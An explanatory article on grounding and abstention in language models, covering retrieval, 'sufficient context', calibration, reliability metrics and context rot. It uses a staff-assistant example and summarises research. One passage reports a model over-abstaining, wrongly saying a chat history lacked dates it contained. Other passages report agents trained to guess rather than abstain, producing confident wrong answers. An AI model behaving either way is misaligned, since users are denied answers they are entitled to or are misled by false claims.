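# Context, grounding and abstention in language models: how they shape accuracy and trust

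## How a language model answers from memory and from supplied text

A large language model is a program that takes text and calculates what text is likely to come next. Chatbots, AI search tools and many company help desks run on such models. The same model can answer a question correctly, state a falsehood just as fluently, or reply that it does not know. The outcome depends a good deal on what text the system's builders supply along with the question, whether they require every answer to be based on a source, and what they let the model do when the information is missing.

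In the invented example used throughout, an employee asks her company's staff assistant how many weeks of parental leave she gets. The answer is 16, up from 12 last year, and it is in this year's staff handbook. The assistant is an ordinary commercial language model with the company's branding, and nobody trained it on the handbook.

### One token at a time

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the Claude models, Anthropic's *Glossary* puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could write next. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a model might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% (made-up numbers). The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. A setting called temperature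 controls how random the pick is. The program nearly always takes the most likely token at a low temperature and takes others more often as the temperature rises. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers.

This loop has no step for looking up information or checking the finished sentence against the world. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, which often helps, but they produce that reasoning through the same loop.

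The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then train it further, partly on human ratings of its answers, until it behaves like an assistant rather than autocomplete. Parametric knowledge consists of the facts the model has learned in training and can state without a supplied document. The name comes from the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

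Language models now have a very good memory for well-known subjects. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, measuring separately whether a model had stored a fact and whether it could recall that fact when asked. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which of the two failed. The strongest models had stored over 95% of the facts. Their remaining trouble was mostly with recall, especially of rare facts and on questions that reverse the usual wording, such as asking for a parent's child when most text names the child's parent. Letting the models reason before answering helped them recall more.

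Wikipedia facts are a favourable test, though, because they are public and many other texts repeat them. The employee's question is much harder to answer from parametric knowledge. The handbook is an internal document that probably wasn't in the training data, and even if it was, the policy might have changed since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a training data cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, so a policy adopted that July could not be in its parameters. But the model was trained on plenty of text about other employers' leave policies, enough to make some number of weeks a likely continuation.

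### What enters the context

The context is all the text a model is given when it answers. The employee typed one sentence, but the model usually also receives a system prompt, which the University of Virginia's guide to AI terms describes as a hidden prompt that sets rules of behaviour for the whole conversation. The context includes the earlier turns of the conversation, any documents, and the results of any searches. Anthropic's *Context windows* guide counts the response itself too, since each new token depends on those before it, and compares the whole context to a "working memory".

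Supplying the handbook page changes the probabilities of the model's next words but not its parameters. With "Employees are entitled to 16 weeks of parental leave" in the context, "16" becomes by far the most likely number to follow. The model still needs parametric knowledge to read English and to connect "how many weeks do I get" with "employees are entitled to", so an answer "from the document" always draws on both the document and the parameters.

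There is an upper limit, the context window, and it has become large. Anthropic's recent models accept up to a million tokens. At roughly 2,000 characters a page, a 400-page handbook comes to about 230,000 tokens, so the company could paste in the whole thing and have room to spare. (Whether it should is another matter; the same guide warns that accuracy falls as the context grows.)

### Retrieval, step by step

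Many collections are too large to paste in, and long contexts cost money on every question. The usual remedy is retrieval: finding the relevant passages first and giving the model only those. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, combined a text-generating model with a searchable index of Wikipedia, and the combination set new records on three question-answering tests. They called the two parts parametric and non-parametric memory. For the staff assistant, the process would go like this:

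1. **Split.** The company cuts its documents into passages. The 2020 system used passages of 100 words, as *Retro-li* (2024) describes it.
2. **Search.** The system converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near one another, and compares it with the stored text, a step that Google Cloud's *Generative AI glossary* describes. Some systems match keywords instead, or do both.
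3. **Rank.** It sorts the passages by how well they match and keeps the best few.
4. **Insert.** It puts those passages into the context next to the employee's question.
5. **Answer.** The model writes its reply, token by token, as it would with any other context.

Each step can use only what the previous step passed on. If the split leaves the heading "Parental leave" in one passage and "16 weeks" in the next, the search may never find the number. Ranking can also fail, because a passage can closely resemble the question without answering it. For example, a page on how to apply for parental leave uses most of the same words as the page that states how much leave employees get.

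The 2020 system trained its retriever and its generator together. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) later showed that the smaller models of the time improved significantly without joint training, when results from an off-the-shelf search of Wikipedia were added to the question. Today a model can also run searches itself, reading one set of results before choosing the next query. The passages still have to be in the context before they can affect the answer.

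### Three outcomes and how to count them

A response to a factual question can be correct, wrong, or an abstention. Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, which is different from refusing a harmful request. Suppose the company tests two versions of its assistant on the same 100 staff questions. Version A may abstain, and it answers 80 of them. Version B must answer all 100, and it gives the same replies as A on those 80.

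| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 72 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 |
| Abstained | 20 | 0 |
| Accuracy (correct answers out of all questions) | 68% | 72% |
| Coverage (questions answered out of all questions) | 80% | 100% |
| Selective accuracy (correct answers out of questions answered) | 85% | 72% |

B has the higher accuracy, but it gives false information to 28 employees, compared with 12 for A. B answered the 20 questions that A did not, and got four right and 16 wrong. Those four correct answers make B look better if accuracy is the only measure. Selective accuracy means little without coverage, because it can mislead in the other direction. An assistant that answers only one question out of 100, and gets it right, scores 100%.

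Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the plain version: answers with 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. To measure it, they sort answers into groups by confidence and compute

$$1 - \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b \rvert$$

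where $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $N$ is the number of all answers, $\bar{y}_b$ is the share of the group that is right and $\bar{c}_b$ is its average stated confidence. A perfect score is 1. Say version A attaches "95% sure" to 40 of its 80 answers and gets 38 of them right, which is exactly 95%. It attaches "90% sure" to the other 40 and gets 30 right, which is only 75%. The gaps are 0 and 0.15, each group has half the weight, and the score is 0.925.

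Good calibration alone does not show which answers to check. If A had put "85% sure" on all 80 answers, with 68 of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the employee would have no way to pick out the 12 wrong ones. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

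People commonly call a model's wrong answers hallucinations, but researchers have used the word both for text that its source does not support and for statements that are false about the world. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the word first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to anything in a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. As models began to answer questions without a document, usage shifted towards the second meaning.

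In one example, a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. Someone who studies summarization might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true.

The staff assistant can go wrong in either sense without the other. If it has last year's handbook and answers "12 weeks", the handbook supports the claim, but the claim is false. If it has no document and answers "16 weeks", the claim happens to be true, but no supplied text supports it. From here on, "hallucination" means a plausible falsehood presented as fact, and "unsupported" describes a claim that the supplied text does not back, whether or not it is true.

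The difference between the two kinds of hallucination matters when comparing hallucination rates. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) calls them factuality and faithfulness hallucination, and says that inconsistent definitions make rates hard to compare between studies. Liu and colleagues want every test to state what it takes as true, what the model can observe of it, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. That would help a good deal, but many published rates come without this information, so a 5% rate in one study can measure something quite different from a 5% rate in another.

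### Right once and right every time

The table above counts one answer per question. Because a model chooses tokens partly at random, a second run might give different counts, and an employee who gets "16 weeks" on Monday and "12 weeks" on Tuesday has good reason to stop asking. Reliability therefore involves more than average accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues take its components from aviation and nuclear engineering: consistent results across repeated runs, tolerance of small changes such as a rephrased question, failures that users can foresee, and limits on the harm those failures cause. Across 15 models, they found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

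Two measures capture the first component. Pass@k is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it gets right in all k. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, 20 times each. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks and every time on 18%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on the share of tasks completed in all 20 attempts.

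An assistant can answer "12 weeks" every time and still be wrong. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, therefore separates cases where repeated attempts agree on the right verdict from cases where they agree on a wrong one.

To test models on easier tasks than these, Google DeepMind released a benchmark on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people can solve without special knowledge, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it gets every variant right on every repeated run.

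The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). All five could solve every family when one success in four attempts was enough, so inability does not explain the drop.

Some of the drop is arithmetic. If a family requires sixteen right answers (four variants, four runs each) and each answer has an independent 97% chance of being right, all sixteen will be right only about 61% of the time. The leading models do much better than that, which suggests that their errors cluster on a few prompts rather than occurring at random.

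The scores do not estimate how often models fail on easy questions in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The staff assistant only has to read a page of text, so it should do better than the exam suggests, but one correct answer does not guarantee that it will be right every time.

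### One question, five contexts

Whether a response to the employee is good depends on what the assistant has in its context. Five versions of her question reappear in later sections.

- **(a) No document.** The assistant should abstain: it does not have the company's policy, and the personnel department does. It may add what is common elsewhere if it labels this clearly as general information.
- **(b) The right page.** It should answer "16 weeks" and point to the page. The context is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information for a definite answer.
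- **(c) The whole 400-page handbook.** It should give the same answer and point to the same page. The other 399 pages should make no difference.
- **(d) Last year's handbook.** It should report 12 weeks as last year's figure and warn that the policy may have changed. This is only possible if the date appears somewhere in the context.
- **(e) A related page without the answer**, such as the one on how to apply for parental leave. It should abstain on the number of weeks, explain what the page does cover, and direct her to someone who knows.

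## Sufficient context: when the supplied text is enough to answer

The page on how to apply for parental leave is about the right subject, but it isn't enough to answer the employee's question. Much earlier retrieval research sorted passages by relevance, which could mean anything from being on topic to containing the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, proposed a more precise test. A context $C$ is sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is a plausible answer to $Q$ given the information in $C$.

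"Plausible" here means that an answer is of the right kind, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place. The context is insufficient if the text is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if it lacks specialist knowledge needed to answer the question.

Entailment is a different relation, because it starts from an answer that somebody already has. It holds when the text supports that particular answer, whereas sufficiency only requires the text to lead to some answer. The employee's five contexts show how relevance, sufficiency and entailment come apart (the true answer is 16 weeks):

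| Context | On the topic? | Sufficient? | Entails "16 weeks"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) No document | No | No | No |
| (b) The right page | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| (c) The whole handbook | In part | Yes | Yes |
| (d) Last year's handbook, with no date on it | Yes | Yes | No |
| (e) How to apply for leave | Yes | No | No |

Last year's handbook counts as sufficient even though its answer, 12 weeks, is wrong. Joren and colleagues deliberately defined sufficiency so that it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. A working system has no reference answer to compare with, so it couldn't apply a test that depended on the truth. The reference answers in research datasets also contain mistakes, which would distort the labels. However, a page clearly marked with last year's date may not settle a question about this year.

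Sufficient context can therefore be false. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a false one and counted abstention as the right response. The altered passage is still sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition. Unsurprisingly, small models told to abstain when they lacked good evidence did so when the evidence was missing, but mostly failed to when it was false.

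### Bob, Mia and Ali

In one difficult case that Joren and colleagues discuss, the question is where Bob was born, and the context says only that his mother was born in New York. This makes New York a better guess but doesn't establish it as the answer, so the context is insufficient. If the text adds that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it becomes sufficient. The reader may combine facts as long as the text supplies the link between them.

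Real systems invent such links. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) describes a model that was asked how much a company raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising. The model replied that the company had raised no money that month.

If someone asks what sport Mia plays, and the context mentions a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the question is ambiguous. Joren and colleagues still call the context sufficient, because it contains the answer for either Mia. A good reply would give both answers or ask which Mia the person means. A model that answers only "basketball" may mislead the user even though its context is sufficient.

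A context can be insufficient because it is ambiguous. For example, if the question is what country Ali lives in, the context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because it could mean Paris, France or Paris, Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend makes the context sufficient.

This standard is strict, since most people would simply say France, and it also depends on what the reader knows. The train detail answers the question only for someone who knows that no railway runs from Texas to France. Joren and colleagues allow ordinary background knowledge like this and exclude specialist knowledge, but they don't draw an exact line between the two, so two careful people could label the same case differently.

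### The automatic rater

Joren and colleagues needed a program to apply the definition to thousands of cases. They first hand-labelled 115 pairs of question and context from four existing question sets. They deliberately made these pairs hard, often by including text that named the right person or thing without answering the question. They then gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, the definition and one worked example. The model had to list the smaller questions that the main question depends on, answer each from the text, and output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient.

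It agreed with the human labels in 93% of cases without seeing a reference answer, though with only 115 cases the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 96%. Two simpler methods that need the reference answer did worse. Checking whether that answer appears in the text was right 81% of the time, and a model trained to detect entailment was right 83%. When the entailment model labelled a context sufficient, it was nearly always correct, but it missed 27% of the sufficient contexts. This is expected from the definitions, because a text that entails the reference answer is sufficient, but a sufficient text may lead to a different answer.

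The main study used three question sets:

- FreshQA has 452 questions about facts that change over time, each with hand-picked web pages. The rater found 77.4% of the contexts sufficient.
- Musique has questions that require two to four linked facts, each with 20 text snippets. In a sample of 500, 44.6% of the contexts were sufficient.
- HotPotQA has questions about Wikipedia articles. For a sample of 500, the researchers retrieved the five best-matching passages, and about 44% of the contexts were sufficient.

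On two of the three sets, more than half the questions came with text that was not enough to answer them. Scoring a model on such a set without checking whether the text is sufficient mixes the model's failures with the retriever's.

### What the models of 2024 did

The models in this study are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Retrieval made answers more accurate overall and made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

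Sufficient context didn't guarantee a correct answer. On the hand-labelled cases with sufficient context, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong 14% of the time and GPT-4o 13%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was wrong only 3% of the time but abstained on 11%. Better retrieval alone would not have fixed these errors, because the context already contained the necessary information.

More surprisingly, across the three question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose context the rater had labelled insufficient. Joren and colleagues looked through these answers and found several explanations, but didn't count how often each applied.

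Some of the correct answers given without sufficient context were lucky guesses. A model that guesses on "Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year?" will be right about half the time, and the same goes for a question about which of two bands has more members. If a question is ambiguous, the model may also happen to pick the intended meaning.

In other cases the text supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The context named the film's actresses but not their roles in the series, so the roles had to come from the model's training. Other questions required cross-referencing long lists of events and winners. Arguably, the context for these was sufficient and the rater stopped checking too early.

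Sometimes the model had learned the whole answer in training. Joren and colleagues believe that this explains most of the 35–62%. It can't explain all of it, because many correct answers remained after they removed the questions the model could answer without documents. Some cases were mistakes by the rater or by the model that graded the answers.

The 35–62% range also depends heavily on the choice of questions. On the hand-labelled set, where the questions were harder to answer from memory, models were right on only 8–23% of the cases with insufficient context. They abstained on 50–73% and were wrong on 15–40%.

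### Should a model abstain whenever the context is insufficient?

It is tempting to turn the definition into a rule. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. If the context is insufficient, the model lacks the information it needs to answer correctly.
2. A model that lacks the information it needs should abstain.

The correct answers described above undermine premise 1, and with it the conclusion that a model should abstain whenever its context is insufficient. The model's parametric knowledge may include the information that the context leaves out.

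Not all of those correct answers count against the premise, though. A model that guesses "yes" and turns out to be right still lacked the information. A rater error is no counterexample either, because the context was in fact sufficient. Only the answers that came from memory, alone or combined with partial evidence, show that the premise is false, and nobody has measured what share of the 35–62% they make up. I.e., the rule is too strict, but by less than the headline figure suggests. (Premise 2 is open to dispute as well, since a likely guess is sometimes worth having. That depends on what errors cost.)

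For the staff assistant, premise 1 is close to true, since the handbook was probably not in the model's training data. Abstaining when the context is insufficient is a good rule for private or very recent facts but a poor one for well-known public facts. Joren and colleagues use a different method, which combines the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer.

One response is to change the definition. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, object that a yes-or-no label attached to the text ignores which model will read it. They measure sufficiency as the probability that a given model answers correctly from a given question and set of evidence:

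$$p^*(x) = \Pr\left[\hat{y} \text{ is correct} \mid x\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question together with the evidence, and $\hat{y}$ is an answer sampled from the model. They estimate the probability by sampling ten answers and counting the correct ones. The same page can then be sufficient for a model that knows the missing fact and insufficient for one that doesn't. This accounts for memory and partial evidence, but not for luck. In one of their tests, the model chooses among four diseases, so blind guessing scores 25%. Measuring the probability also requires reference answers, which Joren and colleagues did not need.

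*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) also focuses on the text, but it evaluates each part of a question separately instead of giving the whole question a single label, because a model may need to answer one part and abstain on another. If the employee asks how long her leave is and how to apply for it, the application page is sufficient to answer only the second part.

### False confidence or partial evidence

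Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident, and so more likely to give a wrong answer when it should abstain. The fall in abstention doesn't establish this, because a model should abstain less when it is given the answer. On FreshQA, Gemini's abstention rate fell from 100% without context to 18.6% with it. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions, so a system that answered exactly those would have fallen to 22.6%, close to Gemini's rate. Most of the fall is therefore what a good system would have produced, although the total doesn't show whether Gemini abstained on the right questions.

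In several experiments, models given irrelevant text usually abstained, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of text causes false confidence. *I Don't Know* (2026) tested systems built on a GPT model and a Mistral model with 30 questions. Given irrelevant passages, the systems replied "I don't know" in 114 of 120 runs with the GPT model and in all 120 with the Mistral model. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model was told to answer only from the context and received three true but off-topic passages. It abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer 83.7% of the questions with no context and a different instruction. This is over-abstention if the user just wants the answer, but it is correct if every answer must come from the documents.

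The evidence is mixed. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that when all their passages were unhelpful, models became strongly overconfident and less accurate, even on questions they could have answered without any passages. The explicit instruction in *In RAG We Trust?* probably explains part of the difference between the two papers' results.

Text that partly answers a question has a more consistent effect. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) studied questions such as which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The recorded answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but some pages mention only the broader family, hyperlipidemia. The models could choose among five diseases or select "Not enough information to tell". Qwen2.5 7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page mentioned neither the disease nor its family, and on 55.3% when the page named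 only the family.

Some of that gap arose because the two groups contained different questions. After adjusting for this, Rayeed and colleagues found that, compared with the uninformative pages, naming the family lowered abstention by an average of 13.8 percentage points across three small models. About half of the extra answers were wrong. In a further test on pages that did name the disease, abstention was 17.4 points lower when they replaced its name with the family name than when they deleted the sentence containing it, so the family name itself reduced abstention.

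The models answered more often even though they had little more information to help them choose. In the main analysis, the wrong options were all close relatives of the right disease, so the family name often did little to tell them apart. Adding an instruction to abstain when a page named only a broad category didn't stop the models from answering more often.

Li and colleagues measured the mismatch between a model's confidence and its success rate on questions that need three linked facts. They padded each context to three paragraphs with distractors so that its length didn't reveal how many of the facts were present. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to answering now instead of seeking more information. With only the first two facts, the model's confidence was 0.71 and its success rate was 0.06. Before any special training, confidence rose with every supporting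 paragraph, even though success stayed near zero until the final fact was included.

So the models respond to partial evidence, but more to the amount of related material than to whether the deciding fact is there. This matters in practice because a retriever that misses the right page will often return a related one. For the staff assistant, the risky context is (e), the application page. An unrelated page about parking permits would probably do less harm.

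The reply format also affects whether a model answers or abstains. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) gave models an incomplete stored memory that contained an outdated value. The leading models never gave that value when they could reply in free text or mark the information as insufficient. When the answer field required a number, they gave it 72–100% of the time. A company that connects its assistant to a form with a required "weeks of leave" box may not notice that it has removed the option to abstain.

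### Newer models with search

In the 2024 study, each model received a fixed set of passages. Models that run their own searches have more chances to detect that an answer is missing. Studies from 2026 find that the problem persists, though its size and form vary a lot between models.

"Unanswerable" can mean two things. Some questions have no answer, or none until the user clarifies something, and the model's memory can't help with these. Other questions have an answer that the search tool can't find but that the model may still be able to produce from memory.

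In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind with 1,188 questions, pairing unanswerable ones with similar answerable ones. The unanswerable questions asked about unknown facts (who won the 2030 World Cup), rested on false premises (how many eggs tigers lay) or left out a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%.

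Much of that fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, and one of them improved slightly. The direction is fairly consistent, but the overall average makes the effect look larger than it was for most models.

The same study found that what the search returned affected abstention far more than whether the model searched. Models abstained correctly 89–99% of the time when the results contained only documents that signalled a problem with the question, such as a contradiction or a statement that nobody knows the answer, but 16–20% of the time when the results contained only documents that seemed to support an answer. Documents that signalled a problem made up just 13–22% of what the models retrieved. People write down what they know much more often than what nobody knows, so a search for a nonexistent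 answer usually returns related facts instead of a warning.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) makes the flaw in an unanswerable question harder to see by placing an unanswerable step inside a chain of two to five linked facts. Ten models received each of its 889 questions with and without search, and with no instruction to abstain. A response counted as correct only if it declined or qualified the answer for the right reason. Search lowered the share of correct responses in nine of the ten models. Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 39.6% to 26.8% and GPT-5.4 from 28.5% to 25.2%. The exception, Qwen3.5-397B, rose from 41.4% to 42.9%, the best score with search.

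Although these models abstained less often when they could search, false answers fell in eight of the ten. GLM-5.2, for example, went from 72.0% false answers to 32.5%, but on 51.2% of questions it used up its eight permitted searches without giving a final response. That would annoy a user, but it's better than being misled. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, and its false answers rose from 68.8% to 72.7%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that search interferes with correct abstention than that it causes hallucination. The researchers also switched off the models' explicit reasoning modes, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

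Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) provide the best evidence on questions whose answers exist but are outside the search tool's reach. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, they deleted the passages containing the answers to 557 questions from a Wikipedia index and let models search what was left. The tool still returned its best matches, as search tools do, and the models were told to write "unknown" if they could not answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on fewer than 3% of the questions. Depending on the model and question set, they answered 28–42% correctly from memory and 35–53% incorrectly. The automatic grading was strict, so the wrong-answer figures are upper limits.

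Those correct answers correspond to the 35–62% from 2024. As before, always abstaining would have discarded many correct answers along with the wrong ones. But the wrong answers were at least about as common under this grading, and the user had no passage to check the answers against.

Chandradevan and colleagues also ran a version in which the tool returned a short notice that it had found nothing reliable. Qwen3-8B abstained on 12–15% of questions when given the irrelevant passages and on 91–97% when given the notice, so the passages seem to have prompted its answers. Across all the models, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. The abstention rates of Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly changed and stayed below 5%, which suggests that these models were answering from memory regardless of the passages.

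Training explains at least part of this. Developers often train search agents by rewarding only correct final answers. A wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model this way and found that it abstained on 0–2% of questions.

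## Too much context: length, position and misleading passages

A model can give a wrong answer even when its context contains the right page. In case (c), where the staff assistant receives the whole 400-page handbook, the 399 irrelevant pages sometimes affect the answer. Researchers call it context rot when a model's accuracy falls as its context grows, even though the context still contains the answer.

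Adding 399 pages changes several things at once. The context gets longer, and the relevant page may now be in the middle instead of at the top. The new pages include distractors, passages that resemble the evidence needed but don't answer the question, such as the rules on adoption leave. And if the employee asks about "time off when the baby comes", her question shares few words with a page headed "Parental leave". That hardly matters when the page is alone in the context, but it may matter when the model has to pick it out of 400.

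Separating these effects matters because they call for different remedies. Cutting unrelated pages helps only if length itself does harm, and moving the best passage to the top helps only if position matters.

### Chroma's test of 18 models

Much later work builds on Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells retrieval software, so it benefits if people conclude that long contexts work badly, but it published its code so others can check the results.

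Most of the experiments hide a sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and ask a question that the sentence answers. Chroma's researchers kept the question and needle fixed and added text around the needle, using eight lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell as the text grew, and distractors lowered it further. The needle's position made no notable difference. Oddly, the models did better when the researchers shuffled the haystack's sentences into random order. Chroma doesn't claim to know what causes these effects.

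A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Models from every family did much better with the short version. The gap was widest for the Claude models, largely because they abstained with the full history. In one case of over-abstention caused by too much context, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes, and replied that the history didn't give the dates, although it did.

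The full histories also contained some distractors, so the gap is not due to length alone. The needle tests have a milder version of this problem. Many haystacks were on the same topic as the needle, so longer haystacks also had more sentences that looked like the answer.

### Length alone

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. Separately, they asked the model to copy the facts and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

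They report that performance fell by 13.9–85% even with perfect retrieval. Both figures are in their detailed results, as percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 96% to 11% at adding three numbers from a list of 50 when the filler reached 30,000 tokens. Mistral-7B lost 13.9 points on multiple-choice questions with 7,500 tokens of filler. But the same results include smaller losses, of 5.4 to 12.3 points, for Llama on school maths problems, so the range leaves out the mildest cases. "Perfect" is also generous. In the 85-point case, Llama copied the text exactly 83% of the time. (Exact copying is a stricter test than finding the right fact, so this doesn't explain away an 85-point loss.)

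Both of those models are small, but Du and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, using blank space as the filler. GPT-4o never lost more than 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths problems, but Claude lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions at 30,000 tokens. The Claude figures may be unreliable, because the rows for the adding and coding tasks are identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

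Their cleanest test uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text. Before writing each token, the model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. Du and colleagues masked the filler by forcing its weights to zero. The small models could then use only the facts and the question, as in the short version, though these were still far apart in the text. Accuracy fell by 7.9 to 50 points at 30,000 masked tokens. It also fell when the facts were right next to the question, after the blank space. Du and colleagues connect this to training, in which some positions in a text are used less often than others.

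Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking is not a fair test of length, because it leaves a long gap in the position numbers, and models are not trained on such gaps. Liu placed a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, such as random words or one repeated sentence. A small Qwen model found the code 96–100% of the time. When Liu masked the filler at 32,000 tokens instead of leaving it visible, accuracy fell to about half.

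Blank space may not be neutral filler either, since thousands of blanks in a row are themselves an unusual input. On multiple-choice questions, the same Qwen model scored 59.1% with no filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with 4,096 tokens of blank space.

The evidence that length alone does harm is weaker than the title of Du and colleagues' paper suggests. Neutral text does little or no harm when the task is to look up one fact. Its effect on reasoning at greater lengths is still unknown, because Liu tested visible neutral text on the multiple-choice questions only up to about 4,000 tokens, and only with a small model.

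### Position: mostly history for strong models

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long context, and much worse when it was in between. This became perhaps the best-known fact about long contexts. Many guides still advise putting the most important passage first or last.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarises the usual explanation for why models are weakest in the middle of a text. Tokens at both ends receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, and the first few tokens receive spare attention even when they are unimportant. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its main title with an earlier paper, traces the pattern to training. Tasks that require recalling distant information favour the start of a text and tasks that require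 recent information favour the end, so a model trained on both does worst in the middle.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the original set-up with newer models. They gave each model 20 documents, put the one with the answer in five different positions, and asked 500 questions in each language. In English, the gap between the best and worst position was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per position, the 2.1-point gap could easily be chance. Gaps were often larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Position made almost no difference for models that reason at length before answering.

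*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews work finding that position matters even less in ordinary retrieval, because distractors also end up in the positions the model favours. Reordering passages is easy and may still help a small model, but it probably isn't worth much effort for a leading model working in English.

### Distractors

To isolate distraction, researchers have to keep the length fixed and change only what the filler contains. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave two small models 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. In the hard version, the other 19 were the passages that best matched a keyword search but didn't contain the answer. In the easier version, they replaced 15 of the 19 with poor matches from the same collection.

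With only the right passage, Phi-2 gave exactly the expected answer 52.5% of the time. This fell to 24.5% when 19 strong distractors were added, and rose to 30.5% when weak ones replaced 15 of them. Length and the number of passages can't explain this 6-point difference, so distraction has a separate effect. The difference may understate distraction's share of the 28-point total loss, because the easier version still contained four strong distractors. The other model gained 4.5 points on this measure, which could be chance, and the gain disappeared when the passages were longer.

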